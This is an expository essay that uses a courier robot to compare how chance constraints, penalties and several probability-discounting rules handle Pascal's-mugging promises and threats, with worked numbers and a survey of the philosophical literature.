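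Randomizing between plans often gains little in engineering problems. In 200 path-planning problems with randomly placed obstacles, it lowered the cost in 37, often only slightly. In a simulated Mars landing with a risk cap of 0.1 percent, the best mixture used a safer plan with probability 84.9 percent and a riskier one with probability 15.1 percent, which shortened the rover's expected drive by about 0.1 percent. But randomizing raises the courier's expected reward by a factor of more than 60 million, because the prize can be arbitrarily large.

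Whether a mixture of plans respects the cap depends on whether the observer knows which plan was chosen. Ono and colleagues imagine 1,000 Mars landers, of which 999 must land successfully. Sending 849 to one site and 151 to the other meets that requirement on average. With a single lander, a coin toss picks the site, and someone who knows the result may see a plan that violates the constraint.

Recalculating after the toss doesn't necessarily catch this. Brázdil and colleagues update the risk limit after every random outcome. They subtract the risk that the other outcomes would have contributed, and divide what is left by the probability of the outcome that occurred. For the courier, this gives

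$$\frac{0.001-0.9375\times0.0004}{0.0625}=0.01$$

The new limit equals the probability of a crash when crossing the motorway. A designer who wants the original cap of 0.001 to hold after the toss has to either forbid randomization or apply the cap again at that point.

### The threat

If the robot refuses the mugger's demand, there is a $10^{-20}$ chance of a loss of $10^{30}$. The planner's response depends on whether the designer only puts this harm in the failure set or also subtracts it from the reward.

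Brázdil and colleagues' model puts harm only in the constraint. An agent that reaches a failure state stays there and earns nothing more, but it receives no penalty. When the courier's failure set includes the threatened event, refusing has a failure probability of about $0.0004+10^{-20}$, well within the budget. Refusing earns 10 and giving in earns 0, so the courier refuses and delivers its parcel. The size of the threatened loss doesn't affect this decision, and it would take about 60 quadrillion such threats at once to use up the remaining 0.0006 of the budget.

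The robot does give in to a threat if the chance that the stranger will carry it out is above 0.0006, because refusing would break the constraint. A planner that may randomize gives in only as often as it must, so if the chance is 0.0012, it refuses half the time. This seems a sensible way to treat a person who might carry out a threat, but the planner would respond the same way to a threat to scratch its paint if the designer had counted scratches as failures.

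If the designer also subtracts the harm from the reward, refusing is worth $10-10^{10}$. The constraint permits both choices, and the robot hands over the parcel.

Leaving harm out of the reward has a drawback, because the planner then ignores any risk below the cap. Suppose the courier can save a second by driving through an amber light, which adds 0.0005 to its crash probability. The total is 0.0009, still below the cap, so the robot drives through if the second is worth anything. In experiments by Brázdil and colleagues, the planner likewise took more risk when the cap allowed it. In a small maze containing gold and traps, it earned 40 on average when it could take no risk. With a cap of 0.1, it earned about 47 and failed on 9.4 percent of runs, and with a cap of 0.25, it earned about 52 and failed on 19.6 percent.

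A modest penalty for ordinary crashes would make the robot more careful without making it vulnerable to the threat, as long as the reward excludes or caps the threatened $10^{30}$. But a stranger whose threats fail can promise the robot a benefit instead.

### The shadow price of failure

Economists call the value of slightly relaxing a constraint its shadow price. Here it is the expected reward that the planner could gain per unit of extra crash probability. In the risky promise, switching from the delivery to the motorway adds $10^{10}-10$ to the expected reward and 0.0096 to the crash probability. For a planner that may randomize, the shadow price is therefore

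$$\lambda=\frac{10^{10}-10}{0.01-0.0004}\approx1.04\times10^{12}$$

This is the penalty of about a trillion per crash at which an unconstrained planner would be indifferent between accepting and refusing. For a prize of $V$, with the same $10^{-20}$ chance of delivery, it becomes

$$\lambda(V)=\frac{10^{-20}V-10}{0.0096}$$

The shadow price grows in step with the prize. If the designer sets the crash penalty equal to the shadow price, the expected penalty on an ordinary delivery does too.

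| Prize | Shadow price of a crash | Expected penalty on an ordinary delivery |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ | 9,375 | 3.75 |
| $10^{24}$ | about 1.04 million | about 416 |
| $10^{30}$ | about $1.04\times10^{12}$ | about $4.2\times10^{8}$ |
| $10^{40}$ | about $1.04\times10^{22}$ | about $4.2\times10^{18}$ |

An ordinary delivery earns 10, so with a penalty above 25,000 the robot would do better to stay in the depot. With a penalty of exactly 25,000, it accepts the risky promise once the prize exceeds $2.5\times10^{22}$. No fixed penalty both keeps the robot working and makes it refuse the promise however large the prize, but a chance constraint does, provided the planner doesn't randomize.

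If the planner may randomize, a fixed penalty fails for a different reason. The constrained planner accepts one time in sixteen. An unconstrained planner always accepts if the penalty is slightly below the shadow price, and never accepts if it is slightly above. At the shadow price, accepting and refusing score equally, so the penalty doesn't determine how often the planner accepts. Ono and colleagues prove more generally that all the policies in an optimal mixture score equally when the penalty equals the shadow price. *ReLOAD* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the idea that a designer could solve a constrained problem by putting the correct penalties into a single fixed reward.

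Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar case about training neural networks. In one of their examples, the designer wants to minimize $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below some limit $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. The solution is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$, but no value of $c$ gives this answer if the designer instead minimizes $\cos x+c\sin x$. When $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the limit. When $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which keeps $\sin x$ further below the limit than necessary and makes $\cos x$ larger than it needs to be.

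Ramirez and colleagues recommend constrained methods and, as an illustration, use a penalty that rises while the solution violates the constraint and falls when there is room to spare. In an example they reproduce, finding a suitable fixed penalty took seven training runs. The courier's designer would have to repeat that search for every new offer the mugger chose to make.

### Gambles that cost only reward

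A chance constraint blocks gambles that raise the probability of failure above the allowed limit, but not gambles that sacrifice only reward. Suppose a permitted policy gives the agent a prize $V$ with some positive probability $p$. Raising $V$ doesn't change the policy's failure probability, so the policy remains permitted. As $V$ grows, the term $pV$ in the policy's expected reward eventually exceeds the expected reward of every other permitted policy. The planner is therefore just as fanatical in choosing among permitted policies as it would be without the constraint.

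The mugger can therefore get anything the robot values if losing it doesn't count as a failure, such as parcels, battery charge, time or money. He would get the most by making it safe for the robot to comply. If he moved the collection point from the motorway to a side street with a total crash probability of 0.001, even a planner that never randomizes would bring him every parcel. To stop this, a designer has to change the objective, for instance by truncating it so that very improbable prizes don't count.

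### When expected reward is undefined

The courier can compare its options because each has a finite expected reward, but de Blanc's agent, which has unbounded utility and considers every computable hypothesis, cannot compare its own. Besides the assumption about probabilities, de Blanc's 2009 theorem assumes that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and that for any number, a program can find a finite sequence of perceptions that guarantees a utility above that number.

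The proof constructs environments that match everything the agent has perceived so far and then produce one of these high-utility sequences, whatever the agent does. Gathering evidence first doesn't help, because each of these environments assigns that evidence probability 1, so Bayes' rule never lowers the environment's probability.

A chance constraint removes policies from consideration, but these environments yield their enormous utilities under every policy. Unless high utility always comes with a crash, the expected utilities of the permitted policies fail to converge, just as those of the forbidden ones do. The probability of a crash is still well defined, so the planner can tell which policies the constraint permits, but it can't rank them by expected utility.

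The result applies only to some agents with unbounded utility. The wiki entry on Pascal's mugging at LessWrong, an online forum, warns that people sometimes take it to show that all such agents are inconsistent. De Blanc thinks the assumption about perceptions is perhaps the most questionable, and compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of family and friends rather than the family and friends themselves. The theorem also does not apply to some unbounded utility functions that are uncomputable. For instance, if the utility of a sequence of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it, every policy has a finite expected utility.

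Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study general utility functions for AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives weight to every computable environment and favours simple ones. They prove that an optimal policy exists if utility is continuous, which roughly means that two histories have almost the same utility if they agree for long enough. With finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a continuous utility function is bounded, so their result doesn't cover an agent with unbounded utility. But bounded utility alone doesn't guarantee an optimal policy. In their example, an agent gets utility $1-1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$, and zero if it never does. It can always do better by waiting one more step before acting, so it has no best policy.

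### Adding exploitation to the failure set

A designer might respond by keeping the constraint and expanding the failure set to include giving up a parcel and receiving nothing in return. Accepting the promise then has a failure probability of almost 1, so a planner that doesn't randomize refuses it however large the prize. Such a planner also refuses the threat, even if the harm counts in the reward, because giving in is now a failure. A planner that may randomize still accepts the promise about six times in 10,000, because accepting even that rarely has an expected reward of about six million.

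Exploitation is hard to define. A rule against paying and receiving nothing would forbid buying fire insurance, which brings no payout in most years. It would also forbid most searches for survivors at sea, which usually find nobody.

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, describes a long shot that seems worth taking. A warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She promises to release it for some pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would pay her, but not a shifty man who offers to save a quadrillion people in another dimension by magic, even if the two offers had the same expected value. The rule against paying for nothing forbids paying either of them.

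The designer could look instead at how the other party arrived at the prize. The muggers in Russell's dialogue set their prizes to fit the victim's probabilities. Russell contrasts them with donors choosing between mosquito nets and a speculative project that might help far more people. The donors are trying to estimate how much good they can do, and nobody is adjusting the figures to exploit them. A planner could therefore count paying anyone who had tailored a prize to its probabilities as a failure. But a mugger can name an enormous number without first asking for the victim's probabilities, as Yudkowsky's stranger does.

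Kaczmarek instead looks at the story itself, and calls an outcome outlandish if it happens only in models of the world that the agent gives very little credence. Snow in Los Angeles is rare, but it fits the models most people believe, whereas magic that reaches other dimensions doesn't. Kaczmarek argues that rational agents may ignore outlandish outcomes. A designer could use the same test to decide which payments count as failures.

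Kaczmarek's first version measured how far an outcome would force the agent to revise its understanding of the world, averaged over the theories it found plausible. He rejects it because the averaging can let the agent ignore events it should consider. For example, if an agent gives 49 percent credence to each of two theories and 2 percent to a third, it may be able to ignore the events the first two predict, and so treat the event the third predicts as certain. His final version therefore also depends on how much credence the agent gives to the models that support an outcome.

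He accepts that this doesn't make an agent immune to exploitation, since the warlord could throw the medicine into the sea whatever the weather. But he thinks it prevents a mugger from making up for an implausible lie by telling a bigger one. As the promised reward grows, it must eventually exceed what any one person could realistically deliver. This may not stop Balfour's mugger, who relies on plausible facts about the long-term future.

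To use the test in a failure set, someone has to decide which models count and what credence is too low. If the designer lists the outlandish stories in advance, a mugger can invent one that isn't on the list. If the planner decides, it has to estimate the probability of the models behind a story and compare it with a threshold. This is a form of probability discounting, even if the program implements it as part of the failure set.

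## Rules that discard improbable payoffs

A designer who wants the courier to turn down the safe promise can leave the prize out of the calculation. Tarsney traces this idea to a 1714 letter from the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli to Pierre Rémond de Montmort. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, quotes Bernoulli's view that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they offer a very great expectation.

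The philosopher Bradley Monton revived the proposal in 2019, named it Nicolausian discounting and argued that people ought to follow it. In 2014, Nicholas Smith had defended the weaker claim that people may rationally ignore very small probabilities but don't have to.

### The St. Petersburg game

Bernoulli wanted to solve a puzzle that he had invented himself. In its usual form, a player flips a fair coin until it lands on heads and wins $2^n$ dollars if that takes $n$ flips. The probability of needing exactly $n$ flips is $2^{-n}$, so every possible length of the game adds one dollar to the expected prize:

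$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}2^{-n}\cdot 2^{n}=1+1+1+\cdots=\infty$$

Anyone who maximizes expected money would pay any price to play, even though three players in four win 4 dollars or less. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli replied that an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. But the prize could be days of life, which may not lose value in this way. If utility is unbounded, prizes that grow fast enough will also make the expected utility infinite again.

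Suppose the player ignores every outcome with a probability below $10^{-9}$. The longest game that still counts has 29 flips, with a probability of about $1.9\times10^{-9}$, since a game of 30 flips has a probability of about $0.93\times10^{-9}$. The 29 remaining outcomes each add a dollar to the expected value, so the game is worth 29 dollars.

The game's value rises by only about 10 dollars each time the threshold becomes a thousand times smaller. Rethink Priorities' essay *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, gives a value of 99 dollars for a threshold of $10^{-30}$.

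Earlier writers suggested much higher thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the probability that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people usually ignore that risk. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risk of death at 47 and at 37, which he thought would worry nobody.

| Threshold | Longest game that counts | Value of the game in dollars |
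|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 13 flips | 13 |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 17 flips | 17 |
| 1 in a billion | 29 flips | 29 |
| About 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 50 flips | 50 |
| 1 in $10^{30}$ | 99 flips | 99 |

### Discarding outcomes or states

Bernoulli's remark leaves open what a "case" is. In outcome discounting, which Kosonen calls naive discounting, it is a possible result. The planner drops every outcome whose probability is below the threshold $t$ and scales up the other probabilities until they add up to 1. An option $X$ is then worth

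$$V_t(X)=\frac{\sum_{p(o)\ge t}p(o)\,u(o)}{\sum_{p(o)\ge t}p(o)}$$

where $p(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ and $u(o)$ is its utility. In the following example, the courier draws one of a hundred tickets, and the threshold is 0.02. That is far too high for real use but makes the arithmetic easy.

| Reward | Probability | Probability after outcome discounting |
|---|---|---|
| −500 | 0.01 | 0 |
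| 0 | 0.39 | 0.402 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.598 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 600 | 0.01 | 0 |

The draw has an expected reward of 10.8, but outcome discounting values it at 5.98. The result depends on which rewards are equal. If the two large prizes were both 500, they would form a single outcome with a probability of 0.02. The rule would keep that outcome and value the draw at 15.96.

The planner also needs a rule for telling outcomes apart. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a driver deciding whether to wear a seatbelt. The chance of an accident on the trip may be 1 in 100,000, but the chance in any particular inch is far smaller. If each inch counts as a separate outcome, the driver can ignore them all. Kosonen proposes merging outcomes that have the same utility into one. This doesn't help when every outcome has a different utility, as when each point on a dartboard has a different prize and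 the dart has zero probability of hitting any particular point.

State discounting drops improbable states instead of improbable results. A state is a way the world might turn out, such as the drawing of a particular ticket. The planner groups states together if each option it is comparing has the same payoff in all of them. An example from Kosonen, again with a threshold of 0.02, shows the difference.

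| Ticket | Probability | Option A pays | Option B pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 3 to 100 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |

State discounting drops the first two rows because each has a probability of only 0.01. In the remaining row, B yields 1 and A yields nothing, so the planner chooses B. Under outcome discounting, A has a 0.02 chance of yielding 1,000, which is just large enough to be kept. A is then worth 20 and B 1, so the planner chooses A.

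If the alternative to A were a guaranteed payment of 10, the planner would have no reason to separate tickets 1 and 2. It would treat them as one state with a probability of 0.02 and count A's prize again. The value of an option can therefore depend on what else is available, and Kosonen shows that this can make a planner's preferences cyclic. A designer can instead compare each option separately with a baseline, such as doing nothing.

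### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, examine a cleaned-up version of the view that Smith and Monton defend. Kosonen credits them with tail discounting, which doesn't depend on how anyone divides up the outcomes. The planner lines up an option's outcomes from worst to best, removes a total probability of $t$ from each end and averages the rest. If $Q(r)$ is the utility at rank $r$ in this line, with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, the value is

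$$V_t(X)=\frac{1}{1-2t}\int_t^{1-t}Q(r)\,dr$$

For the courier's draw, the planner removes 2 percent from each end.

| Reward | Position in the line | Probability | Probability left after cutting |
|---|---|---|---|
| −500 | 0 to 1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 to 40% | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 40 to 98% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 400 | 98 to 99% | 0.01 | 0 |
| 600 | 99 to 100% | 0.01 | 0 |

The remaining outcomes have a total probability of 0.96 and an average of 6.04. If both large prizes were 500, they would still fall in the top 2 percent and the value would not change. With a threshold of $10^{-9}$, the St. Petersburg game is worth about 29.9 dollars under tail discounting and 29 dollars under outcome discounting. Rethink Priorities uses tail discounting in a tool that helps donors divide their money among causes.

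Quantile discounting is coarser. In its simplest form, the planner averages the utilities at a few fixed positions in the line and ignores the rest. With positions at 25, 50 and 75 percent, the courier's draw gives 0, 10 and 10, which average 6.67. Using only the middle position gives the median, which tail discounting also approaches as the designer raises $t$ towards one half.

### The courier refuses both the promise and the threat

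Suppose the threshold is $10^{-9}$, far above the $10^{-20}$ chance that the stranger's promise comes true. Outcome discounting drops the prize because its probability is too small. Tail discounting drops it because it lies entirely within the top billionth of the line. Under both rules, accepting is worth 0 and delivering is worth 10, so the robot keeps its parcel. It would do the same for a prize of $10^{300}$, whether or not collecting the prize involves crossing a motorway.

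Both rules also protect the robot from the threat because they discard the threatened loss. Refusing is then worth 10 and giving in is worth 0, so the robot refuses and delivers its parcel.

Tarsney names both kinds of resistance. Narrow Positive Anti-Fanaticism requires an agent to prefer at least some sure outcome to any sufficiently improbable chance of something better, however good. Narrow Negative Anti-Fanaticism requires an agent sometimes to run a tiny risk of something worse, however bad, rather than accept a sure loss. Outcome discounting and tail discounting each meet both requirements in the courier's choices.

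The stranger can still succeed by making his story more believable. If the robot gives the story two chances in a billion, the prize's probability is above the threshold, and $10^{30}$ is more than enough to make the robot pay. He can also succeed if the robot already has a fair chance of a vast reward, such as one chance in a thousand of receiving $10^{30}$ for some unrelated reason. Rewards of that size then extend well below the top billionth of the line. The promise adds $10^{-20}$ to their probability, which raises the value by about $10^{10}$, so a robot that uses tail discounting pays.

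Kosonen makes the same point about an agent who assigns a non-negligible probability to going to heaven. A planner can avoid this result by applying the cut to the difference each option makes relative to a baseline. The stranger's offer then has only a $10^{-20}$ probability of making a vast difference, so the rule discards it.

Ignoring improbable harms as well as improbable gains is less attractive when the harm is real. If one of the courier's routes had one chance in ten billion of causing an explosion that would kill a million people, the robot wouldn't take a route even a metre longer to avoid it. With a threshold of 0.001, it would also ignore its ordinary crash probability of 0.0004, even if the designer had included a crash penalty in the reward. Tail discounting removes the cases that conditional value at risk is designed to measure.

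### Discarding only the gains

A designer may want the robot to be sceptical about miracles and still careful about explosions. One-sided discounting ignores improbable gains but counts improbable harms in full. To apply it, the designer chooses a neutral point $n$, above which an outcome counts as a gain and below which it counts as a harm. The value of an option is

$$V_t(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[\min(u(X),\,c)\big]$$

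where $c$ is the highest utility that the option has a probability of at least $t$ of reaching or exceeding. If that utility is below the neutral point, $c$ equals $n$. Anything better than $c$ counts only as $c$, while every outcome below the neutral point keeps its full weight.

For the courier's draw, with a neutral point of 0 and a threshold of 0.02, the highest such utility is 400. The prize of 600 therefore counts as 400, the loss of 500 counts in full, and the draw is worth 8.8.

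With the threshold back at $10^{-9}$, the robot refuses the stranger's promise, because the prize counts as 0. But it gives in to the threat, because the threatened loss counts in full, which makes refusing worth about minus ten billion.

| Rule | Value of accepting the promise (delivering is worth 10) | Value of refusing the threat (giving in is worth 0) | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
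| Expected reward | $10^{10}$ | about $-10^{10}$ | Accepts the promise, gives in to the threat |
| Outcome discounting | 0 | 10 | Refuses both |
| Tail discounting | 0 | 10 | Refuses both |
| One-sided discounting | 0 | about $-10^{10}$ | Refuses the promise, gives in to the threat |

The same pattern appears in an agent whose utility has a ceiling but no floor. A stranger who knows the rule will threaten the robot on every run instead of offering rewards, and he will get every parcel.

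### The neutral point

One-sided discounting also requires the planner to distinguish a gain from an avoided harm. Suppose a flood is about to destroy the depot, a loss of $10^{12}$. The robot can send a warning, at a cost of 10, that has a $5\times10^{-10}$ probability of saving the depot. The warning reduces the expected loss by 500.

The robot's choice depends entirely on the neutral point, since the facts about the flood are the same in both cases. If the neutral point is the depot as it stands, the flood is a harm and the chance of preventing it counts in full, so the robot sends the warning. If the neutral point is the flooded depot, the almost certain outcome, then saving the depot is an improbable gain, so the robot ignores that gain and saves its 10.

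Kosonen finds a similar problem in stochastic discounting, a rule that limits improbable gains and improbable losses separately. In her example, the threshold is 0.02, and a person can take either a certain dollar or a gamble with a 0.01 chance of losing 1,000 dollars and a 0.99 chance of gaining 10. If the rule measures from the person's present wealth, the loss is too improbable to count, so the gamble is worth 9.90 dollars and she takes it. But suppose she has 2,000 dollars and the rule measures from zero wealth. Ending up with 1,000 dollars is then a smaller gain instead of a loss, and the rule counts it because she is certain to have at least that much. The gamble is worth about 2,000 dollars and the certain dollar leaves her with 2,001, so she takes the dollar.

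A mugger can exploit a neutral point that depends on what the robot already has. The mugger first promises $10^{30}$ in return for the parcel, and the robot refuses. He then says that the reward is already in an account in the robot's name and that he will erase it unless he gets the parcel. The robot gives this story the same probability, $10^{-20}$. Handing over the parcel still leads to a $10^{-20}$ chance of $10^{30}$, and refusing still leads to 10. But if the neutral point in each state is whatever the account contains, refusing now creates a tiny chance of an enormous loss, so the robot hands over the parcel.

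Rewording also works in the other direction, making a planner ignore a threat. Someone who wants it to skip a safety check can describe the accident as the normal course of events and avoiding the accident as an improbable benefit of the check. The planner then ignores that benefit.

A fixed neutral point, such as a total reward of zero, stops the story about the account from working, because having $10^{30}$ counts as a gain however the stranger describes it. He can instead claim that the robot has already lost $10^{30}$ without noticing, and promise to undo the loss. If the robot gives this claim a probability of $10^{-20}$, refusing leaves it with that chance of ending up at about $-10^{30}$, and paying removes that chance. This promise has the same possible outcomes and probabilities as the original threat, so the robot pays.

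If a planner weighs the total value of the world, a fixed neutral point can also make its choices depend on the past in odd ways. Kosonen notes that someone who uses stochastic discounting and learns that the past was much better than she had thought might have to start counting a tiny risk she previously ignored, because the world's total value would now stay above zero even if the loss happened.

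A designer could avoid choosing a neutral point by always cutting off only the top tail. The robot would then treat any improbable improvement on an option's likely results as a gain. It would refuse to send the flood warning, because the chance of saving the depot falls in the top tail, and it would still give in to the threat.

The failure set in a chance constraint also separates harms from everything else, but the designer chooses what it contains. A crash belongs to the failure set whether the stranger describes avoiding it as a benefit or as a narrow escape. The constraint depends only on whether the crash happens, so the planner doesn't have to measure how far the result lies from zero. This works well for events that clearly either happen or don't. For harms that come in degrees, such as lost money or poor health, the designer still has to decide how much counts as failure, and any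 harm the designer leaves out has no effect on the constraint.

### Reasons for having a threshold

Monton's case for discounting small probabilities starts from the fact that people live only once. Someone who maximizes expected utility may choose a life that will very probably go badly for a remote chance that it will go extremely well. In an example from Rethink Priorities, one option has a 0.001 chance of winning a million and otherwise loses 10, while the other pays 990 for certain. The gamble has a slightly higher expected value, 990.01 against 990. Over millions of rounds, the rare wins would make up for the losses, but someone who takes the gamble only once will almost certainly lose.

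The usual reply is that expected utility is the best guide over a lifetime of choices, because average results tend to approach expected ones. Kosonen tests this reply with a dialogue in which Satan offers Pascal a bet every fifty years. Satan will create an immense number of happy planets if a biased coin lands on heads, but everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for the next fifty years if it lands on tails. Satan makes the offer 20 million times, and in one version the chance that heads ever comes up is one in a googolplex, a 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros. Pascal accepts because the expected value is enormous. The almost certain result is a billion years of pain, so in this case maximizing expected utility is a bad guide even over the long run.

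The courier is in a similar position if it accepts the promise on every run, because it loses a parcel each time and will almost certainly never receive the prize.

Monton derives his own threshold from the 50 dollars he would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. That price puts the threshold between $2^{-50}$ and $2^{-51}$, or about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The courier's probability of $10^{-20}$ is about 50,000 times smaller, so a robot with Monton's threshold would refuse the promise. He regards the threshold as subjective within reason, but thinks each person should use the same one in every context. The method turns an intuition into a number but does little to justify it. Someone who would pay only 30 dollars has a threshold about a million times higher.

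Smith compares decisions to carpentry. If a plan calls for a board 10.5 cm wide, it also allows some error, say 2 mm either way, because a board within that range does the job just as well. He argues that a theory of practical decisions must allow some tolerance too, so that for any lottery, an agent may rationally ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold greater than zero.

This principle does little to determine the threshold. Smith doesn't propose a single threshold for all situations, and he allows that lotteries with finitely many outcomes may have none. The courier's promise has only two outcomes, so the robot could satisfy his principle with a threshold of $10^{-21}$ and still pay. Rethink Priorities also worries that the argument begs the question. A carpenter can explain why 2 mm makes no difference, perhaps because the fittings work equally well across that range,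 but critics of discounting deny that small probabilities make no difference.

Monton also argues that people cannot assign well-considered probabilities to remote possibilities. Suppose a mugger offers a billion dollars for a wallet containing one dollar, and the victim thinks there is about one chance in a billion that he will pay. If she keeps the wallet, a second mugger might offer two billion. Giving the first mugger the wallet then maximizes expected value only if her chance of receiving the two billion is below about one in two billion. Nobody can reliably tell whether the true probability is above or below that. Monton thinks people shouldn't make life-changing decisions that tiny changes to such guesses would reverse.

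The limits of human thinking may not seem to apply to a planner, since a program can easily store $10^{-20}$. Rethink Priorities bases a similar argument on the limits of the evidence. For example, weather forecasting may be able to distinguish a 10 percent chance of rain from a 30 percent chance, but perhaps not 11 percent from 12 percent. When the evidence isn't precise enough to distinguish two probabilities, a planner may treat them as equal, so it may use zero for a probability too small to distinguish from zero.

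On this account the threshold varies with the evidence. Particle physicists can test very small probabilities much more precisely than people forecasting the next century can. Suppose the courier's company has records of a million meetings with strangers, none of which led to a magical payment. From these records, the company can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the probability of such a payment is below about three in a million. A probability of $10^{-20}$ is far too precise to have come from the data, so the robot could treat the promise as worthless.

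The argument doesn't apply to the St. Petersburg game, because the probabilities for a fair coin are known exactly. Someone also has to decide, somewhat arbitrarily, how uncertain a probability must be before the planner may round it down.

Rethink Priorities doesn't recommend rounding down in every such case. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and the evidence puts a missile's chance of stopping it between zero and 1 in 900 million. Wasting a missile is much less serious than losing a chance to save humanity, so Rethink Priorities favours acting on one of the higher probabilities in the range. If there are also tiny chances that terrorists will steal the missile or that some other disaster will follow, acting and not acting could both be serious mistakes, and rounding down is easier to defend.

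This advice is hard to apply to the stranger's threat. By his account, the planner would lose $10^{30}$ by wrongly ignoring him and one parcel by wrongly obeying him, which seems to favor obeying. But the essay's reasoning also requires the planner to consider remote possibilities that the stranger left out, including the chance that obeying him would itself cause the harm.

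## Objections to discarding improbable payoffs, and the replies

A planner that discards improbable payoffs refuses the stranger's promise, but it applies the same rule to every other decision, and critics have found cases where the rule leads to strange choices. Tail discounting, which removes the best and worst outcomes up to a fixed total probability, avoids some but not all of these problems.

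### Splitting one outcome into many

As the seatbelt example showed, outcome discounting ignores every outcome if the planner divides them finely enough. Tarsney discusses two repairs. The planner could ignore only outcomes many times less probable than the most probable one. Or it could remove the least probable outcomes until their probabilities add up to the threshold. With either repair, the planner always has some outcomes left to compare.

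A mugger can get around both repairs. Suppose the stranger adds that if the vast prize fails to arrive, he will pay one of $10^{21}$ equally likely tips, each less than a penny. Each tip has a probability of about $10^{-21}$, so the prize, at $10^{-20}$, is now the most probable single outcome, and the first repair keeps it. The second repair removes a trillion of the tips, which uses up a threshold of $10^{-9}$, so it also keeps the prize. In both cases the robot hands over the parcel.

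This trick fails against tail discounting, which ranks outcomes by reward instead of probability. The prize ranks highest, so the rule removes it along with the largest tips. Accepting is then worth a fraction of a penny, so the robot delivers its parcel.

Tail discounting still behaves oddly near the threshold. Suppose one option improves $10^{80}$ lives with a probability just below the threshold, and another improves a single life with a probability just above it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the rule favours the second option, however close the two probabilities are. The rule also permits some long shots that are almost identical to ones it forbids, and they suggest that a vague threshold may ease this related problem. But a program needs a definite threshold. The designer could reduce the weight of improbable outcomes gradually, but the weight would reach zero at some probability.

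### Turning down a free improvement

Suppose someone offers the courier robot a free raffle ticket with a one-in-ten-billion chance of winning a million. If the robot discards payoffs with probabilities below $10^{-9}$, it ignores the prize and is indifferent between taking the ticket and leaving it. This violates dominance, the principle that an agent should prefer an option that is sometimes better than another and never worse.

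Outcome discounting can even rank a worse option higher. Suppose the robot draws one of a hundred tickets and the threshold is 0.02. Option A pays 100 for ticket 1 or ticket 2 and nothing otherwise. Option B is the same except that ticket 2 pays 101. The extra unit splits one payoff with probability 0.02 into two with probability 0.01 each, so the rule drops both and values B at 0, compared with 2 for A.

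Beckstead and Thomas answer the dominance objection by using the discarded outcomes as tie-breakers. If two options have the same value after tail discounting cuts off the extremes, the planner compares the expected values of the parts it removed. The robot then takes the free ticket. It also chooses B over A, because the two options tie at 0 after the cut and B has the better tail.

A tie-breaker matters only when options are exactly tied. Many planners estimate values by simulation, and small random errors would usually make tied options look unequal. A designer could avoid this by having the planner eliminate dominated options before it estimates any values.

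The tie-breaker can also fail if the discarded part contains a St. Petersburg game. Suppose one option gives the robot a $10^{-10}$ chance of playing the game, and another gives it the same chance of playing a version in which every prize is one unit larger. Both options are worth nothing after the cut, and both discarded parts have infinite expected value, so the planner is indifferent again. Beckstead and Thomas don't know whether probability discounters can reasonably avoid all problems of this kind. This particular problem doesn't arise for a planner with a finite list of finite rewards.

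The mugger can also exploit tie-breaking to a small extent. If he asks for something that has no value in the robot's reward, such as a copy of its delivery records, refusing and complying tie once improbable payoffs are discarded. The promised prize then breaks the tie in favour of complying.

### Ignored risks that add up

Tarsney cites Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) for the objection that small risks add up. An agent that ignores a tiny chance of catastrophe every time it acts may make a catastrophe almost inevitable in the long run.

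With a threshold of $10^{-9}$, the courier ignored a route's one-in-ten-billion chance of an explosion. If every robot in a fleet of 100,000 takes the same risk on each of 10,000 runs, the probability of at least one explosion is about 10 percent.

The natural reply is to apply the threshold to a whole policy instead of a single act. Over 10,000 runs, one robot has about a one-in-a-million chance of causing an explosion. This is a thousand times the threshold, so the planner considers the explosion when it chooses a route for all the runs. The same reasoning favours capping a mission's failure probability rather than each step's.

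Replanning does little harm if the planner always considers all its remaining runs. It starts ignoring the risk of an explosion only when about ten runs are left, and the total risk over those runs is no more than the threshold. But a planner that never looks more than five runs ahead will ignore the risk every time.

The designer also has to decide whose actions count as part of the policy. If the company scrapped each robot after five runs, every robot could ignore the explosion even if it considered its whole working life, so the threshold would have to apply to the whole fleet.

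Evaluating large policies does little to help the mugger. Whether he has magic powers is a single fact, the same for every offer, so repeating the offer hardly raises the probability of winning a prize. If his promises instead had independent chances of $10^{-20}$, a policy of paying on a trillion occasions would have a $10^{-8}$ chance of winning at least one prize, which is above the threshold. The probabilities of the explosions do add up, because the explosions are independent accidents.

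### Small shifts in middling probabilities

Discounting rules apply to small probabilities, but a choice can also depend on a small difference between two large probabilities. Tarsney illustrates this with two choices, each involving a prize worth $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number. The first is between a sure gain and a small chance of the prize.

| Option | State 1 (probability $1-2\varepsilon$) | State 2 (probability $2\varepsilon$) |
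|---|---|---|
| Sure gain | 1 | 1 |
| Long shot | 0 | $1/\varepsilon$ |

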